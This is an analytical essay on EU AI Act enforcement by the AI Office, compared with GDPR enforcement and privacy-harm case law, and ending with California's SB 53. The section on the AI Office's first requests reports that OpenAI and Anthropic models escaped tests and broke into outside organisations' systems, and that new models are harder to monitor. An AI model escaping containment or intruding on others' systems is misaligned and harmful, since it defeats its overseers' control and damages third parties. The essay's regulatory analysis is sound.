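Italy's defeat over OpenAI resulted from dividing enforcement among national authorities. A single European regulator would have had power over the company before and after it opened its Irish subsidiary, so the date on a recognition letter would not have mattered. Divided enforcement also explains Ireland's heavy workload, because companies can largely choose their lead authority by choosing where to put their headquarters. It also leads to national differences in when a fine becomes payable and how long an authority has to bring charges. The AI Act's central enforcement of the rules on frontier models should avoid most of these problems.

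Most of the caseload comes from the nature of data protection. Any affected person can complain, so the Garante has to handle complaints about unwanted sales calls as well as cases like OpenAI's. A frontier AI regulator has no comparable stream of individual complaints. The uncertainty about how to apply data protection principles to model training also comes from the nature of data protection, and it would remain even if a single European authority enforced the GDPR.

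Neither cause explains long appeals, which also occur when there is one central enforcer. In a competition case, the European Commission fined Google in 2018 for abusing its dominance over Android phones, but the EU's Court of Justice did not give its final ruling, confirming a fine of €4.1 billion, until July 2026. A central regulator would also still have to prove fault and set a proportionate fine, the requirements on which Luxembourg's authority lost.

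The amount of money at stake may matter more than the subject or the number of authorities. Romania's regulator usually wins in court, but its fines were so small that even the banks and the energy company among its targets had little to gain from long litigation. The biggest GDPR fines fall on companies that can afford years of litigation, which are also the companies most likely to build frontier models. A regulator of frontier AI will have far fewer cases than a data protection authority, but nearly all of them will be against companies that can afford to appeal.

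## The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Until then the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). By early December the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone. This record is too short to show whether the AI Office can punish a frontier developer, but it allows an early comparison with the data protection authorities, because the AI Office has a different structure and oversees far fewer companies.

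### The powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that become more intrusive as a case develops:

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
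- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can require the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine the developer.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands access or orders a correction. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A binding promise improves on the informal changes that data protection authorities obtained from OpenAI and Meta because the Commission could enforce it later, but it would give other developers no clearer guidance on the law.

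Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to answer. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while a law-firm article on Mondaq gives the Act's usual ceiling of 3% or €15 million. Article 101 supports the higher figure because it lists refusal alongside breaches of the main duties. To impose a fine, the Commission must prove intent or negligence, as under the GDPR.

### The first requests for information

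The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, on 26 August as saying that the requests went out that week. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from the weekend of 29 and 30 August, mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

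The requests covered two subjects. On safety, the AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or AI systems, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the main safety rules.

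The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She had told Euractiv the safety questions did not go to every developer, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

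The AI Office called each document a "simple request for information", and it is not entirely clear what happens to a company that ignores one. Mondaq's article treats failure to answer as punishable, while Euractiv reports that the Commission has to send another request before it can fine the company. The difference matters little for a developer that wants good relations with the Commission, but a company determined to delay could use the extra time.

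### From questions to possible investigations

The safety questions came a few weeks after two disclosures. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then revealed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

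Virkkunen was less reassuring in Lisbon on 9 November. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that the developers did not always know what their AI agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had therefore sent both companies further questions on 6 November.

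*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's anonymous sources date the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen named the day on the record, so 6 November is the better date for the follow-up. The AI Office may also have contacted the companies in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says the Commission received their answers on 24 November, but no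 other source confirms this.

Some headlines in October already said the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In December a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would also face a legal obstacle. The Act exempts some research, and because the incidents happened during testing, lawyers have questioned whether it covers them, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

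The AI Office used its powers three weeks after getting them, which is fast for a new regulator. But it was still reading replies more than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas Italy's data protection authority banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data ten days after the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. The cases differ because the Italian authority was stopping a service that it thought was breaking the law every day, while the AI Office is examining tests that ended before it had the power to act.

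The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may be a better comparison, since the Commission also enforces it centrally. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, and soon opened proceedings against others. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission showed it would investigate. By that standard, the lack of AI Act fines as of December 2026 is not yet a sign of weak enforcement.

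### Staff, skill and access

The most widely reported figure for the AI Office's capacity is 36 people, from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). This figure covers only the unit that evaluates models, not the whole AI Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models, and reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. The two figures are consistent if the 36 people make up one of these units and the other has about 35.

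The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives no staff number for the AI Office. It confirms that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, and it names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. Its members are advisers, so counting them as staff would give a misleading total.

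| | AI Office, for general-purpose models | Data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 71 in the two main units | Varies by country; more than 200 in Ireland |
| Companies watched | Dozens, of which a handful make the most capable models | Potentially millions |
| Main skill needed | Testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards work | Data protection law and ordinary computer security |
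| Access | Documents and, on demand, the model itself | Documents, personal data and company premises |

The AI Office has far more staff per company than any data protection authority. If it supervised 35 model makers, it would have about two people for each. It could send questions within a week to every company it wanted to question, which no data protection authority could do.

But each company also takes much more work to inspect. An official can check a shop's database to see whether it has deleted a customer's address, but nobody can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon by looking inside it. Source code shows how a program trains or runs the model, but the model's abilities come from billions of numbers learned in training. The AI Office has to give the model difficult tasks and see what it does, and the model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. Access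 to a released model also reveals little about newer ones that the company uses only internally.

Few people can do this work well, and the developers want to hire them too. Christoph says few independent evaluators can assess frontier models. He cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The posts planned for 2027 would bring the two units to about 110 staff, some of whom would work on other parts of the Act.

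The AI Office's work is also growing, because it now supervises many AI products as well as models. These products include chatbots that companies build on their own models and AI systems inside very large online platforms. The same team of lawyers might have to check whether a popular chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine while preparing a case about a dangerous model.

### One regulator for a few companies

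*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) uses a dispute about Meta to show the effects divided enforcement can have. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta changed its terms of service. It then argued that it did not need users' consent for personalised adverts because showing them was necessary to fulfil its contract with users. Ireland's authority, which led on Meta's cases, accepted this in a draft decision. Other authorities objected that accepting the argument would turn the GDPR into a formality. The European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish authority, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the change.

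The AI Office would have made one decision, without first spending years arguing with other regulators. That decision might have been wrong, and Meta could still have appealed. A developer also can't change its regulator by opening an office in another country. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

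The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. If OpenAI failed to tell ChatGPT users that they were talking to a machine, the AI Office would handle the case, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. If a French bank made the same mistake with a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the case would go to a French authority. Zhou expects national enforcement to repeat some of the GDPR's problems. The Commission says that effective enforcement depends on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

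The AI Office also has more freedom to choose its cases, because far fewer people have a right to complain to it about a model than can complain to a data protection authority. A company that builds on someone else's model has the right to complain about that model's developer. The AI Office accepts complaints from the public about the AI products it supervises, and it has a secure channel for whistleblowers. But fewer outsiders are left to report a problem that a developer has not disclosed.

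Relying on one regulator also carries a political risk. Data protection authorities are independent of their governments by law, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension. Pressure on the Commission could therefore stop enforcement across the EU, whereas when one data protection authority hesitates, another can sometimes act.

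Yet the Commission represents a market of about 450 million people, so it may resist pressure better than a small country whose economy depends on American technology companies. The first months of enforcement do not show whether it will. The Commission was reportedly preparing to open proceedings against two American developers despite Trump's complaints, but had not yet done so.

### What a regulator has to prove

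Even an independent and well-staffed regulator has to show that a company broke the law. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) argues that this is much easier under the GDPR. A data protection authority only has to show that a developer trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis. It is much less clear how a regulator would prove that a developer had done too little about risk.

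Writing about a 2023 draft of the AI Act, they suggested that legislators had left so much to the companies because regulators lacked the expertise to set the requirements themselves. They also expected regulators to be slow to use new rules, noting that many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which earlier law had already covered.

Their account makes the GDPR look simpler than it is. They thought a developer could hardly ever rely on legitimate interest to train a model on data from the public internet. If so, an authority would have an easy case. But the European Data Protection Board later left that question to each authority, and Meta relied on legitimate interest for its training. The GDPR does help the regulator by making the company responsible for demonstrating compliance, as in Italy's charge about OpenAI's training data.

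Their point about data breaches also weakens their contrast. To fine a company for a breach, an authority usually has to show that the company's security was inadequate for the risk. Data protection authorities have made this judgement many times, and it is much like the AI Office's judgement of whether a company did enough. But the data breach cases were easier to judge, because the harm had usually happened already and experts have agreed for decades that a company should not, for example, store passwords without protection. Experts do not yet agree on how to stop a frontier model from helping with a biological weapon.

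The final AI Act contains some duties that are easy to check and others that are not:

| Duty | What the AI Office would need to show |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | There is no summary, or it is too vague |
| Notify the Commission of a model above the computing threshold | The training passed the threshold and the notice was late or missing |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it do harm | The developer did no such tests, or used methods well below the state of the art |
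| Report serious incidents | A serious incident happened and the developer did not report it properly |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer's measures were not good enough |

Wolff and colleagues' criticism applies fully only to the last duty, and partly to the quality of the testing. The difficulty with the other duties is establishing the facts. Anyone can see that a summary is missing from a website, but the AI Office may need the developer's own records to find out how much computation the developer used.

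The first requests reflect this difference. The AI Office sent copyright questions to companies with an obvious gap, such as a missing summary. On safety, it asked developers to describe what they do, which it needs to know before it can judge whether they do enough. It sent both kinds of question in the same week, so there is little sign so far that it is avoiding the difficult duties, although asking about a duty is much easier than proving a breach.

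The small number of developers could also help. If five of six frontier developers use a safeguard, the AI Office can ask the sixth why it does not. A poor explanation is good evidence that the company did too little. The method fails when all six neglect the same danger.

### The Code of Practice as a means of proof

The Code of Practice makes the duty to reduce risk more concrete. Under its safety chapter, a developer must write a framework that explains which levels of risk it will accept and why, assess each model against that framework, and report the results to the AI Office. Under the Code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Act only requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test their models. The detailed expectation about outside evaluators comes from the Code, although Virkkunen described outside testing as an obligation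 under the Act.

This changes what the AI Office has to prove. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that makes beginners at least 20% more successful at a dangerous laboratory task. The developer's tests find a 30% improvement, but it releases the model without the safeguards. The AI Office could build most of its case from the company's framework and test results. Breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, so the company might reply that it had reduced the risk in some other way, but it would have to explain why it had ignored its own limit.

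If the developer had set the limit at 50%, the same model would have passed, and the AI Office would have had to argue that the limit was too high. It would have needed evidence about how beginners might use the model, how many people would try, and how well the existing safeguards work. Wolff and colleagues identified this problem, and the Code does not remove it. A developer that writes a strict and precise framework is also easier to punish than one that writes a vague framework, unless the AI Office rejects vague ones at the start.

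The Commission has said it will trust the Code's signatories more and ask non-signatories for more information. Christoph identifies Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed. The extra requests Meta faces may encourage others to sign, but signing does not show that a company keeps its promises.

Most of what the AI Office knows has the same weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several supporters complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check what companies say about their computing use and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to run its own tests under Article 92, so it mainly lacks people who can do them.

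Data protection authorities depend on company documents too, but people can ask a company what data it holds on them, and leaks often become public. Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a developer left an alarming result out of its safety report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see more of their work. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

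Six people are watching a single company, while the AI Office has six times that number in its whole evaluation unit. Someone inside the company can follow a model during development, ask the engineers why a test gave a strange result, and see whether the company follows its own procedures on an ordinary working day. The AI Office would normally learn these things months later, and only by asking the right question in a formal request.

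Both companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays.

These limits are partly reasonable, because a report that explained exactly how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a redaction could also make a finding hard to use. If the company removed the name of a product whose monitoring had failed, customers would not know whether they were affected. After a two-month delay, the report could come out when the company had already replaced the model.

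The AI Office is in a better position than the public, because it can demand documents from the developer if it needs them to check compliance. It can also see from a redaction that something is missing. The agreed scope of OpenAI's assessments may be a bigger problem, because if an assessor never looks at a subject, nothing in the report will prompt anyone to ask about it.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks. METR's staff resemble those examiners more in their access than in their authority. A bank examiner works for the state and can report directly to an agency that can punish the bank. METR works under an agreement with the company, and its staff are not inspectors for the AI Office under either announcement.

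The GDPR's closer equivalent to embedded evaluators is the data protection officer, whom many organisations must appoint to check their compliance from inside. The organisation pays the officer but may not tell them how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and the officer has to cooperate with the data protection authority. The AI Act does not require frontier developers to appoint anyone similar. Embedded evaluators probably have more technical skill than most data protection officers, but the law gives them less protection.

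They may also make the shortage of experts harder for the AI Office to solve. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is one of the few organisations the AI Office might want to hire to evaluate their models officially. If the AI Office hired METR, each company could object that METR had seen its rival's secrets, and critics could object that METR depended on the company for access.

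## GDPR compensation claims and the proof of privacy harm

In compensation cases under the GDPR, European judges have disagreed for years about whether someone whose phone number leaks has suffered any harm, and those who think so have struggled to decide how much money it warrants. These cases give little support to the claim, often made by people who doubt the comparison between the GDPR and frontier AI laws, that privacy harm is easy to measure while the danger from an AI model is speculative.

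### Material and non-material damage

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because an organisation broke the law to compensation. Material damage is a financial loss, such as the €800 a thief spends using a leaked card number. Non-material damage is harm without a market price, such as distress or a damaged reputation. The GDPR's preamble lists identity theft, discrimination and "loss of control" over personal data among the harms a leak can cause. But the law does not define damage or explain how to value it.

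Even material damage can be hard to prove, because the victim has to show what caused it. If three companies have leaked the same card number, a customer may know exactly how much a thief took but not which company to sue.

### Political guesses at the Austrian post office

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets the GDPR for national courts, which then decide the individual cases. It first ruled on what counts as damage in *Österreichische Post* (May 2023). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies from social and demographic data, so that it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. It concluded that one lawyer had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company never passed this guess on to anyone, but he had not consented to this use of his data and took offence. He claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling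 of exposure.

The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused him compensation, because Austrian law required such harm to reach a certain level of seriousness. The CJEU rejected that threshold, partly because different judges would set it at different levels. But it also held that a claimant has to show a breach of the law, some damage and a causal link between them. The payment should cover the damage in full but not punish the company.

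Courts therefore have to distinguish a very small harm from no harm, and the difference can depend entirely on the person. Suppose a shop keeps two former customers' addresses for a year longer than it should. When they find out, one isn't bothered, but the other once had a stalker and sleeps badly for a week. Only the second can claim compensation, although the shop treated them identically and no one could tell from its records which of them was harmed.

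### Fear of misuse in Bulgaria

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the country's tax agency and that the personal data of more than 6 million people was on the internet. One of those people sought 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation because she feared that someone might misuse her data in future, or might blackmail, assault or kidnap her. She did not claim that anyone had already misused the data.

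In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU decided that a person's fear that their data may be misused after a GDPR infringement can itself be non-material damage. The national court must check that the fear is well founded, given the circumstances and the person. In January 2024, the CJEU added that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough. That case involved the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, where an employee had given one customer's paperwork to another and recovered it within half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it.

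The Bulgarian ruling also helped claimants by requiring the organisation to prove that its security was appropriate, so the victim of a leak doesn't need to know how the tax agency protected its servers. She still has to prove her own fear, and a successful attack does not prove that the security was poor.

Several hundred people sued the agency. Claims of €510 each would total €255,000 for 500 people, but about €3 billion for all 6 million people affected. Court records are therefore a poor guide to the total harm, since they mostly reflect how many people sue.

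### The Facebook leak and the figure of €100

Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people used Facebook's tool for finding friends to collect data on Facebook users. They entered random sequences of digits as phone numbers, and the tool showed which numbers belonged to which profiles. This worked even for users who had hidden their number, because a separate setting let everyone search for them by number unless they changed it. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online, including names linked to phone numbers.

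One German user sued Meta for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne reduced that to nothing. In *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) largely overturned the Cologne decision and held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage. The user has to prove that he lost control, but not that anyone misused the data or that he was anxious about it. Proven anxiety would increase the sum.

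The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the Cologne judges' reasoning that people have phone numbers in order to give them out. It said that when someone gives their number to people they choose, this is very different from having it permanently online next to their name.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then told the Cologne court how to value the loss of control over personal data. A judge should consider how sensitive the data is, how many people could see it and for how long, and whether the person can regain control. The cost of changing a phone number could serve as a guide. The Federal Court doubted that a single-digit sum would be enough and said it would accept about €100. It did not award this amount, because the Cologne court still had to decide whether Meta had broken the law.

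The €100 figure is a reasonable convention but a poor measure of actual loss. If a new number costs €20 and telling everyone about it takes five hours, valuing each hour at €16 brings the total to €100. But a plumber whose customers all have the old number would lose far more, and a teenager who changes phones every year would lose almost nothing.

Small awards can add up to a large total when a leak affects millions of people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) multiplied €100 by the 6 million Facebook users affected in Germany and got €600 million, before legal costs. Compensation in Germany alone could therefore cost Meta more than twice the €265 million that Ireland's data protection authority fined it in November 2022 over the same leak.

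Meta is unlikely to pay anything close to that. According to Freshfields' *Data Litigation Update* (2024), Meta had won more than 6,000 judgments over the leak before the federal ruling, a success rate of over 85%. This implies roughly 7,000 judgments, or about one for every 850 people affected in Germany. Freshfields, a law firm critical of these claims, also points out that successful users won only a fraction of what the litigation cost. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover €100. The German consumer federation vzbv has brought a collective action that people can join for free, but they still have to sign up.

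Meta said that the federal ruling was inconsistent with the CJEU's recent decisions and that there had been no data breach because nobody had hacked its systems (Insurance Journal, 2024).

### Whether loss of control is damage or only causes it

Lawyers continued to argue about Meta's first point. If losing control of personal data is itself damage, almost everyone whose data is unlawfully leaked has a claim. If it only causes damage, each person must also prove some further harm, such as distress.

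The CJEU's September 2025 ruling in *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* gave both sides some support. A bank employee had mistakenly disclosed details of a man's job application to someone outside the recruitment process. The court held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant shows he has them. Freshfields' *Latest CJEU ruling in the Quirin case* took this as another sign that the court was reluctant to compensate people for a loss of control that had no negative consequences.

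In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof defended its position that loss of control over personal data is itself damage. The case concerned a music streaming service whose supplier had failed to delete customers' data, some of which later went on sale on the dark web. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) describes how the judges compared the CJEU's judgments in several languages, where loss of control is sometimes said to "cause" damage and sometimes to "constitute" it. The judges noted that the CJEU does not require any tangible consequences beyond the loss of control. If the loss were only a cause, the damage would have to be something between the loss and its tangible consequences, and it is unclear what that could be. This is a strong argument, and its opponents do not seem to have a good candidate.

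The German court also considered people whose data had already leaked elsewhere. It held that a new leak still harms them, because more people may obtain the data, but that the earlier leak can reduce their compensation.

The CJEU came closer to settling the matter on 19 March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). An Austrian man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked what data the company held on him. When it refused, he demanded €1,000. The company said he did this systematically to collect compensation. The CJEU held that non-material damage includes loss of control over data, and even uncertainty about whether a company has used it. But the claimant must actually have suffered the damage, and his own conduct must not be its determining cause. In July the German court found his request excessive, according to Mondaq's *Abusive DSARs After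 Brillen Rottler And The EDPB’s VRT/NOYB Decision*.

Allnutt and Becker think this ruling supports the German view, and they are probably right. Companies can still argue that a claimant has not met the requirement of having "actually suffered" the damage, but they have much less room to argue than before. A court in Erfurt had asked the CJEU directly whether a brief loss of control counts as damage, but that case ended in February 2026 without an answer.

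After a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic agency, CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele said in a Latvian television interview that all 1.2 million people affected had a right to compensation, even if nobody had yet misused their data (Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026)). Her remarks were not a court ruling. If each person received €100, the agency would owe €120 million.

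### How much courts award

Even when courts agree that a person has suffered harm, they value it very differently. The examples below come from the Bundesgerichtshof, Mondaq's *New Supreme Court Judgment On Compensation For Unauthorised Disclosure Of Personal Data*, the German law firm RA Plutte, and JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*.

| Court | What happened | Sum |
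|---|---|---|
| Bundesgerichtshof, 2024 | Strangers published a Facebook user's name and phone number | About €100 (suggested) |
| High Court of Eastern Denmark | A municipality accidentally sent a person's mental health details to their spouse's former partner, who used them in a family dispute | 2,500 kroner (about €335) |
| Leipzig Regional Court, 2025 | Meta broke data protection law through its Business Tools, which collect data on people's activity on other companies' websites and apps | €5,000 |
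| EU General Court, 2025 | The EU's anti-fraud office unlawfully disclosed data about a person it had accused | €50,000 |

The largest award is 500 times the smallest sum, and some of that difference makes sense. The claimant in the anti-fraud case lost the offer of a professorship and had medical evidence of harm to their health. Their claim also came under a separate law on EU institutions, which has its own rules on liability. But it is hard to explain why tracking by Meta should warrant roughly 15 times as much compensation as the disclosure of someone's mental health details to a hostile relative. The GDPR leaves the calculation to national law, so people with the same injury can receive different amounts in different countries.

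### Concrete injury in the United States

The US Supreme Court takes a stricter approach. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report from TransUnion, a credit bureau, flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

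In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class members could not sue for damages. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months at issue, and the court found that those people had suffered a concrete injury similar to defamation. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer. The majority also held that a risk of future harm that never materialises does not by itself justify damages.

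The dissenting judges, led by Clarence Thomas, argued that Congress had given each person a legal right to an accurate file and that a violation of that right was enough to sue. Congress had also set damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, but the majority doubted that the harm existed. German judges accept that it exists but have no agreed way to value it.

The 6,332 Americans were in much the same position as the Austrian lawyer, since a company had kept an unwelcome label for each of them in its own files. The CJEU let the lawyer claim compensation if he could prove that his upset was damage. However, there was little evidence that most of the Americans knew about their alerts, and a European court might also have rejected a claim from someone who had felt no distress. The US Supreme Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as an injury. The American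 and European courts therefore disagree most clearly over cases like the Facebook leak, where the German court required neither misuse nor distress for compensation.

The risk was also not entirely speculative. TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the group in only seven months, so it was possible to estimate how many of the others would have been affected in the next seven.

### Citron and Solove's typology

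Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, two American law professors, argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that US courts recognise too few kinds of injury. They distinguish seven:

- physical harm, such as an attack by a stalker who found a leaked address,
- economic harm,
- damage to reputation,
- psychological harm,
- discrimination,
- harm to relationships, such as a patient's lost trust in a doctor, and
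- harm to autonomy, which includes manipulation and lack of control over one's data.

The Facebook user's loss of control would be a harm to autonomy even if he never received a fraudulent call. Citron and Solove also point out that a company can do a little harm to each of several million people. If courts dismiss every claim as trivial, the company has little reason to stop.

Citron and Solove's "Privacy Harms" accepts that courts should look for harm in lawsuits meant to compensate someone. It argues that requiring proof of harm hinders lawsuits meant to deter companies from breaking the law.

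Critics can reply that easier claims attract people who have lost nothing, such as the man with the optician's newsletter. The Bundesgerichtshof acknowledged that lawyers in the Facebook cases often filed near-identical documents assembled from stock paragraphs. But it noted that when millions of people lose the same data in the same way, their accounts will naturally be similar. A rule against manufactured claims, like the one in the optician's case, addresses abuse without excluding other claimants.

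The typology is more useful for identifying harms than for measuring them. A judge who accepts that loss of control is a harm to autonomy still doesn't know whether to award €10 or €1,000 for it.

### Fines without proof of harm

The EU relies on regulators for much of its deterrence, and they don't have to prove harm. In *Österreichische Post*, the CJEU explained that GDPR fines are meant to punish and do not depend on damage to any individual. People can also complain to a data protection authority without having suffered damage. Since a CJEU ruling of June 2026, an authority cannot reject a complaint merely because the person has also gone to court over the same matter, according to Legal 500's *CJEU Confirms Right To Pursue Parallel GDPR Remedies* (2026).

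Speed limits work the same way. The police can fine a driver for doing 100 km/h past a school without showing that a child was nearby, because legislators have already decided that driving that fast there is too dangerous. Similarly, an authority can fine a hospital for leaving medical records unprotected before anyone steals them. The authority has to prove that the hospital broke the rule, but not that it hurt anyone.

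This makes the law much easier to enforce, but it also allows fines for conduct that did no harm. The GDPR partly corrects for this by requiring authorities to consider how many people were affected and what damage they suffered when setting the fine. An authority can therefore establish a breach without measuring the harm, but it needs at least a rough idea of it to choose a proportionate fine.

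Frontier AI laws can also be broken without harming anyone. For example, a large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to publish a safety framework. The difficulty of proving harm is therefore a stronger objection to passing these laws than to enforcing them, because legislators need some evidence that the danger justifies the rule.

### Estimating how often privacy harm happens

That evidence exists for privacy, because leaks are common and their victims can usually be identified from the names in the stolen file. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority alone received between six and seven breach notices a day. Researchers can count these events, follow up a sample of the victims and estimate how many of them lose money.

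Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 online shops have a total of 40 leaks a year, each affecting 5,000 customers. If 2% of these 200,000 victims lose an average of €300 to fraud, the material damage is €1.2 million a year, or €1,200 per shop. The estimate of 40 leaks is fairly reliable, since chance alone would typically change the count by only about six from year to year.

The non-material damage is much less certain. It adds €2 million if each victim's loss of control is worth €10, and €20 million if it is worth €100. The total could therefore be €3.2 million or €21.2 million, depending almost entirely on the value assigned to loss of control. A legislator could still use the estimate to judge security measures. A measure that prevents half the leaks and costs €1,000 per shop would be worthwhile even at the lower value, because it would prevent €1.6 million of harm for €1 million.

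The record is incomplete because companies don't discover every leak or report every one they discover, and secret profiling like that in the Austrian case may produce no notice at all. Victims may also never connect a fraud with the leak that made it possible. The estimates are therefore too low, but researchers can reduce the error with surveys and bank data. They have no such record for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, so their frequency is as uncertain as the damage they would cause.

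## California's definition of catastrophic risk and the attempts to measure it

SB 53 requires AI developers to prepare for catastrophes that have not yet happened. The law specifies how many people a catastrophe would have to hurt, but there is no past record for estimating how often to expect one, as there is for data leaks. Researchers have tried to compensate with tests, experiments, forecasts and written safety arguments. They can measure fairly well what a model is able to do, but can only roughly guess how likely it is to cause a disaster.

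### What developers must do

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the law's computing threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine notes for the IAPP that companies that only build products on someone else's model are very unlikely to be covered (*CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*).

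Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

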